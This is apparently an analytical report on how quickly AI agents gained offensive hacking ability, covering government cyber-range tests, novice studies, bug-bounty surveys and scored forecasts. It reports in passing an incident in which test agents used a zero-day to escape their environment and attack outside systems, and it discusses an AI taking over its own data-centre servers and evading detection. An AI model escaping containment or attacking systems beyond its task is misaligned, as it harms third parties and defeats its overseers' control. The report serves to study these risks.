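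The estimates for the newest models are very uncertain because AISI had too few long tasks. Its suite had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest taking 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The institute had also timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The February figure depends little on the choice of models, since leaving out any one of them gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI on software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

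Even so, the trend is only indirect evidence about long attacks. AISI's tasks are self-contained puzzles, and one can take an expert 12 hours because it needs a difficult idea. Crossing a network takes hours partly because it involves many steps, any of which can go wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 could solve many of the puzzles but never completed The Last Ones.

### What novices could do

In 2025, researchers at RAND gave hacking challenges to novices and to people with technical backgrounds. Participants had eight hours, and some had help from the leading chatbots of August that year. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models.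 It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process hung.

The models and the way people used them had changed at the same time. Someone using a chatbot has to carry out each suggestion, notice when it fails and describe the failure well enough to get a better one. An agent does all this itself and can make many more attempts in an hour, so some of the improvement may come from persistence that the novices couldn't supply. Separating the two effects would have required running the 2025 models as agents or using the 2026 models as chatbots.

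One model also used progress that another model had left on the target system, so at least one of these successes was easier than it should have been. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding because it suggests that agents could exploit systems that were broken into earlier and not fully repaired. They also think CTF tasks are now barely informative, and that tests need people who can detect an attack and respond.

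### A network with no planted route

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range that took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated computer for administrators and automated protection against malware. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no planted attack path, so the agent had to find its own way to administrative control of the research section's Windows computers.

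Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished and that an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on The Last Ones a few months earlier, failed every time. A model with an 80% chance of success per run would succeed 12 times in a row only about 7% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate was probably higher than 80%.

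Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had seen nothing like this behavior in its earlier ranges.

A mistake in the set-up made the task easier than AISI had intended. It let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines, although they still had no login details. AISI had also switched off some built-in Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations depend on. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK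 Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* nevertheless reports the NCSC's view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks.

AISI regards its results as a minimum, since better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could improve them. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute calling them "a floor, not a ceiling". They are a minimum for the models' performance in this range, but they could overstate how well the models would do against a defended network.

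### What the ranges leave out

Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had anyone watching for intruders. In The Last Ones, an agent could set off alarms without penalty. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no human or AI security team responded to incidents. Both ranges therefore let an agent retry almost freely. In a defended network, a failure can end the attack, so an agent is far less likely to finish a long attack, by the earlier calculation.

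Limited evidence suggests that AI agents are weak at stealth. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the NCSC thought attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI agents on several open ranges and found that they could get past some defences on individual machines but left warning signals. The agents also got very different results from run to run and struggled with the long series of steps that follow a first break-in. These tests came before the Astra models, which may do better.

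Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (Irregular, 2026) describes the model as consistently able to find and exploit serious flaws. Astra scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although only one of them could complete Zero Energy. Irregular also found that Astra's successes didn't extend to fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's results, but the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and Zero Energy had some important protections switched off.

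Some evidence also comes from real networks. Lbath and colleagues mention an incident in July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was testing used a zero-day to break out of their environment and went on to attack real systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident shows that agents can carry an attack beyond a simulation, but not how often they would succeed against a prepared defender.

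### Persistence or better steps

Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was the last leading model to fit the pattern of 2024 and 2025 closely. It found hundreds of serious flaws in open-source software, but it built hardly any exploits and never completed The Last Ones. Mythos Preview fit the pattern less well in April, when it completed some long attacks on a poorly defended network. By December, two models were reliably getting through a much better protected one. The gap between finding flaws and carrying out attacks remains mainly in open-weight models, which still trail on long attacks. It may also remain on networks where people respond to an intrusion, but nobody has tested the newest models on those.

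Better models did more to close the gap than more attempts did. With the same limit of 100 million tokens, the average on The Last Ones rose from 16 steps for Opus 4.6 to 28.5 for the strongest US models in July. Repeated attempts are an even less likely explanation for the results on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

But the newer models are also better at persisting. Earlier ones gained little from a larger budget because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, while GPT-6.2 Astra could work productively for 15 hours. When an agent searches thousands of files, a scaffold can keep the search going by starting another run. A single long attack depends mostly on the model's own persistence, so a better model brings more persistence as well as more insight.

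Live defenders are therefore the most informative thing missing from these tests. If failed attempts raised an alarm, an agent that succeeds by retrying would lose much more performance than one that gets each step right. GPT-6 Astra's flat score on evasion is a reason to expect some loss, but nobody has published a test that measures it.

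## What forecasters predicted and what happened

Nobody can score a forecast unless it names something observable and a date. Few forecasts about AI and hacking name both, and hardly any of those concern the discovery of new vulnerabilities. Forecasters mostly predicted scores on contest tasks, the risk ratings that companies give their own models, or the damage that attacks would cause. People who commented on discovery usually expected AI to manage it later than it did, or expected fewer people to have that ability. British officials and testers underestimated AI's progress on long attacks, while the AI 2027 scenario has been about right on them so far. Forecasts of harm are the hardest to check, and the few whose dates have passed tended to predict more harm than the records show.

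### Expectations about finding vulnerabilities

Bruce Schneier made one of the clearest early predictions in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He argued that reading code line by line is tedious work that computers do well, so AI should get good at finding vulnerabilities if people can teach it what one looks like. He gave no date, so we can't judge his timing. But his reasoning has held up, because the searches of 2025 and 2026 often worked by going through code that nobody had the patience to read. His condition mattered too, since older models found only a small fraction of the Linux flaws that Carlini found with Opus 4.6.

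Votipka, by contrast, expected in 2020 that human intelligence would remain necessary, but also gave no date. That forecast hadn't clearly failed by 2025, when people still chose the targets, built the scaffolds and checked the results. It looks weaker after early 2026, when Opus 4.6 picked its own search methods.

In January 2024, the UK's NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, an assessment covering the next two years. The agency expected AI to make exploit development, vulnerability research and lateral movement (getting from one machine to the next inside a network) more efficient. But it thought all three would keep relying on human expertise, so it was "highly likely" that any limited gain would go only to attackers who were already capable. The agency assumed no major breakthrough in AI and warned that one could change the outlook for zero-days.

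Google's Big Sleep found its SQLite flaw nine months later. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, counts twenty more previously unknown vulnerabilities that Big Sleep reported in widely used libraries such as FFmpeg and ImageMagick, all found without human help. People had built Big Sleep, but within the two years discovery needed less human expertise than the NCSC expected. The NCSC's claim about who would benefit held for nearly the whole period, then was out of date within months of its end. Chatbots gave RAND's novices no measurable help in 2025, and the agent that solved the same challenges came only in 2026.

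Published discoveries are an imperfect test of the NCSC's forecast, because the forecast was about attackers and nearly all the discoveries come from defenders and researchers. Criminals and spies don't announce their finds, so the record shows what the tools could do but little about who was using them.

The next assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), judged that the most significant AI development in cyber security would highly likely come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development. Of the forecasts considered here, this is the best about discovery. The NCSC published it after Big Sleep's first find but before XBOW's first place and the final of DARPA's contest, and almost a year before the surge of reports in 2026.

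The NCSC was less accurate about who would gain. It expected better zero-day discovery for skilled attackers who could adapt AI models or build their own, and thought only highly capable states would use AI to its full potential in advanced operations. But Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, found hundreds of serious flaws without special instructions, and first-time finders earned most of the CVE credits in 2026. Newcomers who report flaws differ from attackers who exploit them, but the skill required had evidently fallen for both.

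Even people in the middle of the surge underestimated it, as Stenberg did with his April 2026 guess for curl.

### Contest scores in place of discovery

The AI Digest survey is the best-documented set of forecasts for 2025. AI Digest recruited 421 people through its AI newsletter and X, and Epoch AI reviewed the results with the survey's organisers. The forecasters were fairly junior. Although 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the forecasters thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would go extremely badly.

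They predicted the best score that any AI would reach on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real Python software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional capture-the-flag tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
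| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Cybench has 40 tasks taken from four professional hacking contests, and an AI has to solve each one from start to finish without hints. The forecasters expected the best AI to go from solving 14 tasks to about 25, but it reached about 33. This miss of 20 percentage points was the largest of the five. The same people were nearly exact on FrontierMath and too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, so they weren't underestimating progress across the board. Scepticism about AI in general doesn't explain the miss either, since Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later.

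A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI draws from these explanations two likely reasons the forecasts were too low. Some respondents called the benchmark hard but didn't extend its existing trend. Many also expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a good result on hacking tasks would suggest a dangerous model and bring scrutiny. Someone who expected a score of 80% in private and 60% in public would have entered 60%, so part of the error came from misjudging what companies would publish rather than what AI could do. Too few respondents explained their forecasts to work out how large that part was.

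AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply, supports the first cause. In *Security Forecast*, the scenario's security supplement, Dean (2025) fitted past Cybench scores to a logistic curve, an S-shape that many benchmark scores follow as they approach the maximum. The curve gave 80% for December 2025, two points from the outcome. This comparison somewhat overstates his skill, because he was probably writing later than most of the survey's respondents. He was also predicting a different number, the score of the best unreleased model with up to ten tries per task, at no more than the cost of human labour. Ten tries make the tasks easier, so the true value of the number he was predicting was probably above 80%.

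The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its cyber security risk rating from low to medium in 2025. The median forecaster gave this a 60% chance, and it happened, though the outcome depended on OpenAI grading its own model under its own rules. Respondents gave a 30% chance to a rise from medium to high in the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which also happened. Copies of the two cyber questions on the forecasting site Metaculus add almost no evidence, because *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* attracted only nine forecasters and *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* attracted eight.

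None of the survey's eleven questions asked whether AI would find unknown flaws in real software, although Google had already announced Big Sleep's SQLite find. Capture-the-flag tasks are a poor substitute because their flaws are planted. Discovery questions are harder to settle, since judges have to decide how much human help disqualifies a find. But a question about how many CVE records would credit an AI system would have worked. Lbath and colleagues counted more than eight times as many such records in the first ten months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Forecasting that number would have required thinking about breadth, which a score on 40 fixed tasks doesn't show.

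### The hacking horizon and other forecasts of long attacks

Dean wanted a measure that would still be useful once AIs had reached the top of Cybench's scale, so he defined the "hacking horizon". An AI has a horizon of one hour if it can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a top professional team of five people an hour, at no greater cost than the team's. Longer and shorter horizons are defined the same way.

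He estimated the horizon from Cybench, which lists the time the fastest human team needed for each task, from two minutes to 25 hours. He divided these times by five because contest organisers choose problems that people can solve, whereas a team attacking a real system might have to try about five equally long approaches before one works. An AI that solves every Cybench task, including the 25-hour one, would therefore have a horizon of about five hours. For later dates, he extended the horizon using the scenario's assumption about how much AI speeds up AI research.

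| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon of the leading US company | Implied doubling time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 5.2 months |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 4.6 months |
| April 2027 | | 24 hours | 1.8 months |
| August 2027 | | 400 hours | 1 month |
| December 2027 | | 200,000 hours | 2 weeks |

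Nobody has measured the horizon in these exact terms, since that would take a large sample of tasks that top teams had attempted. AISI's range The Last Ones allows a rough check. It would take one expert an estimated 20 hours, which would be four hours for a team of five if the work divided perfectly. By July 2026, the strongest US models completed it in six or seven of ten runs. Steady growth between Dean's dates would give a horizon of about 2.4 hours for that month, so this result would put the models ahead of his forecast. They would be further ahead if a team needed more than four hours, which is likely because many steps in an attack have to wait for earlier ones. But the range had a planted route and no defenders, and a single range can't represent hacking tasks in general.

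Dean's growth rates have also held up. In February 2026, AISI shortened its own estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, close to the rate Dean had used the previous April.

He expected the leading Chinese company to have a horizon of two hours in December 2026, about six months behind the US leader at his growth rates. Chinese models caught up somewhat faster at building exploits, where GLM 5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview after four months. The gap on long attacks fits his estimate better, as Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones only once in ten runs in July.

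The rise from five hours to 200,000 forecast for 2027 requires AI to be doubling the speed of AI research by the end of 2026 and multiplying it by 1,000 a year later. The forecasts that have come true so far required only that trends visible in April 2025 continue, so their accuracy is little evidence for the later ones.

Dean also used polls of security professionals. Ten participants in a January 2025 session were asked how capable an AI would have to be to take over the servers it runs on, in a data centre built to withstand routine operations by leading intelligence agencies. Their answers point to a hacking horizon of about a year. Dean gave the leading company's AI a 1% chance of succeeding in a partial takeover in December 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, whose horizon was much shorter than a year, escaped their test environment with a zero-day and attacked outside systems. The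 incident doesn't refute the poll, because leaving a test environment is easier than controlling a well-guarded data centre, but it shows that an AI can cause the kind of trouble these questions are about before it is capable of such a takeover.

The NCSC's forecasts about long attacks were more cautious. In January 2024 it expected AI to give states and organised criminals minimal help with lateral movement over the next two years, and novices none. Test results support this, since no model completed The Last Ones until April 2026. A real case from November 2025 fits less well. Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI in an espionage campaign, according to the background to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). By Anthropic's own estimate, AI carried out about 80%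 to 90% of the campaign, including reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft.

In May 2025 the NCSC called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said that skilled people would have to stay involved. On the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" still leaves a sizeable chance that something will happen. The forecast looked sound for six months, and even the espionage campaign supports it, because people still did part of the work. But by December 2026 two models had taken over Zero Energy without help. The forecast was therefore wrong for simulated networks, though it could still prove right for defended ones. The NCSC also warned in the same document that "technical surprise is likely", which was correct.

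AISI made a similar mistake in a forecast that covered less time. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through Zero Energy. Its staff had tested the leading models for years and had access to the range, so they knew more than almost any outside forecaster.

None of these dated forecasts expected long attacks too early, although Dean's figures for 2027 may turn out to.

### Panels on risk and harm

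Some experts have estimated how much AI helps an attacker, without forecasting dates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which a criminal group tricks its way into a large American company, installs malware and steals data or money. In a two-hour online workshop, experts saw five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of succeeding at one step, creating and deploying the malware, if that task were the hardest the AI could solve.

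Professional forecasters in another study put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts put it at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. The range is wide because they disagreed a good deal. Only seven people answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two participants who had misread the question.

The best models have since come close to the top of Cybench, so the experts' higher range is now the relevant one, but we still can't check it. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) point out in *Scalable Delphi* that such a probability depends on its assumptions, and that almost any outcome is compatible with many different probabilities. They add that suitable expert studies are scarce, and they found only two in cyber security that published enough detail for their purposes.

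The second, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), shows how quickly this kind of work goes out of date. Its estimate of the risk from current models used a deliberately conservative count, in which the best of them solved 20 of 42 Cybench tasks, or 48%. When the paper appeared in December 2025, the best reported score was 82%.

Lorenz and Fritz tried replacing the experts with panels of language models. They hid one AI agent's benchmark score and had a panel estimate it from the others. The panels using the two strongest models were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for the mean of the other scores. On CyberGym, the largest errors occurred when the hidden agent had beaten every agent whose score the panel was given. The AI Digest forecasters faced the same difficulty with Cybench, where they had to predict a score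 higher than any yet recorded.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether an AI-enabled attack by a state would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. The threshold was fairly low, since an outage of two hours or a loss of over $1 million would have been enough, and AI-written phishing messages could have made the attack count as AI-enabled. The answer was no. The 67 forecasters' final estimate was 4%, but by then hardly any time remained for an attack. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives a fairer figure, a consensus of 15% about five months before the deadline, down from 20% in mid-January. A single negative outcome can't show that 15% or 20% was too high.

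Forecasts of how quickly attackers would exploit disclosed flaws are easier to check. The NCSC wrote in May 2025 that attackers were already exploiting newly disclosed flaws within days and that AI would "almost certainly" shorten the time further. Lbath and colleagues found no further shortening for flaws published up to mid-July 2026, and most of the speed-up Mandiant reports came too early for AI to have caused it. On this evidence, the NCSC expected the effect too early, but its forecast runs to 2027.

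A 2026 consultation by the US National Academies judged that recent advances would probably favour attackers in the near term, and listed vulnerability discovery first among the tasks AI could speed up for them. So far, CVE records suggest that the owners of code have gained most, though no public record would include attacks that nobody has noticed.

CSIS's *Who Pays?* warns that losses from attacks could multiply, and cites Anthropic's report that companies using Mythos found over 10,000 vulnerabilities within a month of its release. Those companies were looking for flaws to fix, so the number is a measure of how many vulnerabilities existed but little evidence of how many attackers would have found them.

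*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the largest regular survey of expert opinion, was late to cover cyber security. It collects monthly forecasts from computer scientists, economists and other specialists, and its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered major risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises the results, which include cybercrime losses but nothing on vulnerability discovery. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and respondents named cyberattacks among the most likely causes. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, put the chance at 70%, and the general public put it at 35%.

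The panel also predicted the losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims report to the FBI. These reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, after growing about 27% a year since 2022. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses fast, increases of about 19% and 48%. For 2031, the two figures are $46 billion and $70 billion. Many respondents thought the main cause would be deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, so even a large rise in these losses would be weak evidence about software flaws.

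## Whether the prestige of elite hackers misled forecasters

Before 2025, most people who commented on AI and vulnerability discovery expected too little of it. One explanation is that they had the wrong kind of hacker in mind. It has four steps:

1. Prizes, price lists and headlines go to the hardest exploits, so outsiders mostly see those.
2. Observers assume that the rest of the work resembles them.
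3. They conclude that AI will find little of use until it has the skill of an elite hacker.
4. They therefore expect AI's discoveries too late, and watch for the wrong signs, such as a machine winning Pwn2Own.

If celebrated exploits are unusual, most of the flaws that do damage should be more ordinary. If observers generalise from these exploits, people outside the field should think the work is harder than people inside it do. If that impression shapes forecasts, forecasters who explain their reasoning should mention creativity or rare skill. They should also predict that AI will find new vulnerabilities later than it does and carry out long attacks earlier than it does, because they imagine a single hacker who can do both.

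### Software that nobody bothered to attack

The evidence that celebrated exploits are unusual is mostly testimony, and Thomas Ptacek gives the fullest. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, published in March 2026, he describes elite attention as scarce and drawn to the targets that pay most. A criminal who breaks into the neglected machines of a regional bank or hospital chain may collect a ransom, but a reliable way into Chrome is worth much more, so the best people work on Chrome. IT departments everywhere have come to rely on elite hackers working on other targets. AI agents remove the need to choose between targets, and Ptacek expects attackers to aim them at everything, including routers and printers.

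He also says researchers spent about 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on enormous jigsaw puzzles, in which they matched code against known kinds of bug and then worked out whether an attacker could reach the bug and use it. The percentages are figurative rather than measured. He thinks models suit the puzzles because they have absorbed the documented kinds of bug and a great deal of source code, because a test shows whether an exploit works, and because an agent never gets bored. He says deep insight is "sometimes a factor", along with determination, luck and knowing the literature.

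Ptacek at first imagined agents equipped with specialised analysis tools, then learned that Carlini's loop used almost none. The teams in DARPA's contest had also expected traditional program analysis to win. So some experts did expect AI to succeed through sophisticated tools, but that is different from expecting it to need an elite hacker's talent.

Some people Ptacek spoke to were already running simple agent loops over their old targets and finding serious flaws they had missed. This suggests that a persistent search can find flaws after a skilled reader has stopped looking, but Ptacek gives no numbers and doesn't say how closely anyone had looked the first time.

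Before the surge of 2026, Murphy and Stone (2025) had also argued, in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, that a shortage of trained people limits the number of attacks, while weak targets are plentiful. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor authentication. They think many firms with weak security escape attack because few attackers have time to target them, and some people with the skills to do so prefer well-paid software jobs.

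This argument doesn't require AI to be brilliant, or even reliable. If an attempt costs a few dollars, an agent that succeeds against one firm in fifty could still make money for a criminal, even though it would do badly on a test of skill. Murphy and Stone expected a surge of attacks soon. Public catalogues don't yet show whether this happened, because the figures Lbath and colleagues collected measure how soon attackers use a new flaw, not how many small firms they break into.

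Schneier had also based his reasoning on the tedium of the work in 2021, and Nosco's military hackers had shown the value of breadth in 2019. Forecasters therefore had access to the idea that ordinary, patient searching finds many flaws. This weakens the claim that the image of the elite hacker misled everyone, but it raises the question of why so few people used that idea.

### Objections from within the field

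Ptacek tried his argument on veteran researchers, and none disagreed about the direction. One, who works for a large vendor, thought that layers of defence such as sandboxes would keep exploits difficult even after agents made vulnerabilities easy to find. This researcher also expected people who could combine agents with formal program analysis to get the best results.

The part about layers has held up better than the part about tools. Mythos Preview built its Firefox exploits without facing the browser's sandbox, and GPT-6 Astra's successes didn't extend to fully hardened targets. But AISI saw the Astra models build their own tools, without a human expert supplying them.

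The researcher Ptacek considers the smartest he knows made a different objection. This person agreed that agents will produce working zero-days in everything, but expected them all to be variations on well-documented themes. Many techniques have never been written down, and nobody knows whether agents can rediscover them. Ptacek accepts that this leaves room for people at the very top of the field.

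The finds so far are consistent with this objection. Neither Mozilla nor Stenberg has seen AI discover an entirely new kind of flaw. But people rarely discover one either, and a secret technique is hard to test for. If the objection is right, elite hackers have real skills that AI may lack for some time. A forecaster could be right about those skills and still go wrong by assuming that useful discoveries depend on them.

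The Reformed Analyst, a pseudonymous newsletter writer who also writes product documentation for security vendors, replied to Ptacek that the bottleneck had always been deciding which findings matter and fixing them, rather than discovering them, because companies already have more findings than they can use. The writer has an interest in saying so, since vendors sell products for this work, but the claim has some support, as curl's maintainers had to refuse all vulnerability reports for a month. On this view, anyone who watched for a machine as good as an elite hacker, or who only counted discoveries, was tracking the wrong thing.

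### What hackers expected of AI

Bug-bounty companies have surveyed hackers about AI for years. These surveys are the best evidence of how people in the field saw their own skills before AI began finding vulnerabilities in large numbers.

In 2023, Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, asked "Do generative AI technologies outperform the abilities of hackers?" and "Will generative AI technologies eventually replicate the human creativity of hackers?" (*Inside the Mind of a Hacker 2023*). It asked both questions again a year later. Its report published in January 2026 gives a new figure for the first question but leaves the second out of its comparison.

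| Published | Respondents | AI already outperforms hackers | AI will eventually replicate hackers' creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 1,000 | 21% | 28% |
| October 2024 | 1,300 | 22% | 30% |
| January 2026 | over 2,000 | 27% | not reported |

The changes between 2023 and 2024 are small enough to be chance. The rise to 27% probably isn't chance, but the respondents are users of Bugcrowd's platform who chose to answer, so the groups may differ from year to year. All three surveys came before Opus 4.6 and the wave of reports in 2026.

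News coverage focused on the 72% of hackers who thought AI would never match their creativity, and Bugcrowd's *Hackers Say Generative AI Unlikely to Replace Human Cybersecurity Skills* (2023) put that message in its title. But in response to another question, 55% said AI already outperformed hackers (21%) or would within five years (34%). Only 28% thought AI would ever replicate hackers' creativity. Even if all of them were among the 55%, at least 27% of respondents expected AI to outperform hackers without matching their creativity.

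This goes against the third step of the prestige explanation, since a good share of hackers thought highly of human creativity without concluding that AI needed it. Another 45% thought AI would never outperform them. Some of those hackers may have reasoned as the explanation supposes, but a survey of this kind doesn't record their reasoning.

The survey in Bugcrowd's *ITMOAH 2024* (2024) comes closer, because it asked hackers how they provided more value than AI. The leading answers were that they brought creativity AI lacks, could invent attacks AI couldn't predict, and thought outside the box. Bugcrowd added that AI "is not, by itself, automatically detecting vulnerabilities". It published the report on 16 October 2024, days after Big Sleep had found its SQLite flaw, which Google had not yet announced.

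HackerOne similarly wrote in *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021) that automated scanners catch known threats, but that it takes human creativity to combine several minor flaws or find a way around a software patch. Big Sleep's successful run in 2024 started from a past fix and looked for related problems, which is close to looking for a way around a patch. In November 2024, a month after that find, HackerOne's security chief Chris Evans said that "even the most sophisticated automation can't match the ingenuity of human intelligence", quoted in Help Net Security's *How human ingenuity continues to outpace automated security tools* (2024).

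Both companies sell access to human hackers, so they benefit when customers believe that human creativity is irreplaceable. Some of the numbers are also unreliable. Bugcrowd reported in a July 2023 press release that nearly two thirds of hackers thought AI had increased the value of hacking, but its *71% of Hackers Believe AI Technologies Increase the Value of Hacking* (2024) gives 21% for the same year. The 2023 report has the same 21/45/34 split for this question and the one about outperforming hackers, so somebody may have copied the wrong chart. The figures for creativity are consistent across all the documents.

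Hackers described the AI of their time fairly well. Looking back at its 2023 survey, Bugcrowd noted that hackers used language models to read documentation, vary inputs and draft reports, and that none described AI finding the bug for them. About 36% had listed "identifying vulnerabilities" among their uses, though they may have meant that AI helped them search.

HackerOne's survey from October 2025 was equally accurate about the present. Williams, in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, reports that 12% of researchers thought AI would replace them and that 43% saw hackbots mainly as tools for simpler vulnerabilities. She doesn't say how many responded. HackerOne's records supported the latter view, since 78% of valid hackbot findings were cross-site scripting, one of the easiest flaws to check automatically. Less than a year later, Shinobi led HackerOne's business ranking,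 mostly by finding flaws in access control and business logic.

The forecasts about exploitation became outdated sooner. In Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker 2026* (2026), a hacker called bronxi predicted that during 2026 AI tools would handle "low-complexity exploitation" and leave the complex findings to people. Three months later, Mythos Preview was building Firefox exploits. In the same report, 95% of hackers called hacking an art form, and Bugcrowd concluded that AI takes over the boring tasks while people keep the creative ones. That division assumes that the boring tasks matter less, which does not match Ptacek's account of his own finds.

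The surveys show that people inside the field, not only outsiders, were attached to an exaggerated picture of the craft. But most of Bugcrowd's respondents were not elite hackers. In 2023, 57% were aged 18 to 24 and only 29% hacked full-time, so many of them, like outsiders, may have known the famous exploits only secondhand.

### Yardsticks built on elite performance

The image of the elite hacker might have done more harm by influencing what people measured than by skewing any single prediction. A 2024 RAND report on protecting AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, introduced a widely used ranking of attackers. Dean reproduces the ranking in the security supplement to AI 2027.

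| Level | Attacker | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists, or untargeted attacks | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| 2 | Professionals making untargeted or low-priority attacks | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, with about ten professionals | Up to $1 million | Several months |
| 4 | Routine operations by state-backed groups, with about 100 people | Up to $10 million | A year |
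| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, with about 1,000 people | Up to $1 billion | Several years |

An attacker rises on this ladder by applying more skill and money to one target. Untargeted attacks are on the two lowest levels, however many targets they cover. XBOW's sweep through HackerOne in 2025 would therefore have counted as a low-level effort. The ladder doesn't cover the 54 planted flaws that DARPA's finalists found, because finding flaws in open-source code isn't an operation against anybody. Someone waiting for AI to climb from level 2 to level 4 would have seen little sign of progress in either result.

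Once AI does the work, an analyst also can no longer infer from a small budget that an attacker is an amateur. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy range at a median cost of $168, well within the budget that the ladder gives to hobbyists. That range had no human defenders, so the model wasn't operating at state level.

The ladder suited RAND's purpose, because a company guarding a valuable model has to worry about the strongest attacker who might target it. The ladder would mislead only someone who used it to predict how AI would affect the rest of the world's software.

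OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level has a similar limit. Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, a model reaches this level if it can find and build working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given little more than a goal. Big Sleep, XBOW and DARPA's finalists could have multiplied their results many times without coming near that level.

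The Critical level exists to trigger strict safeguards, though, so OpenAI had good reason to set it high. The company also had lower levels, and in 2025 it raised its own rating from low to medium. The level just below Critical, called High, covers models that remove obstacles to larger-scale attacks, so it allows for breadth. A forecaster who followed the whole scale would have seen some movement in 2024 and 2025 that the top level alone did not show.

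Dean's own measures use elite hackers more directly. His hacking horizon compares an AI with a top professional team. He also estimated how many top hackers an AI could replace, which required the AI to complete 95% of a team's tasks. Neither measure accounts for how widely a system searches, so an agent with a 2% chance of success on each program would score close to zero on both, however many programs it searched.

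Even so, Dean's forecasts were among the most accurate of 2025, so comparing AI with elite hackers didn't make them late. But because of that comparison, he didn't forecast how many ordinary flaws AI would find.

### Other explanations for the errors

The prestige of elite hackers has several competitors as an explanation, and each leads one to expect something different.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What happened |
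|---|---|---|
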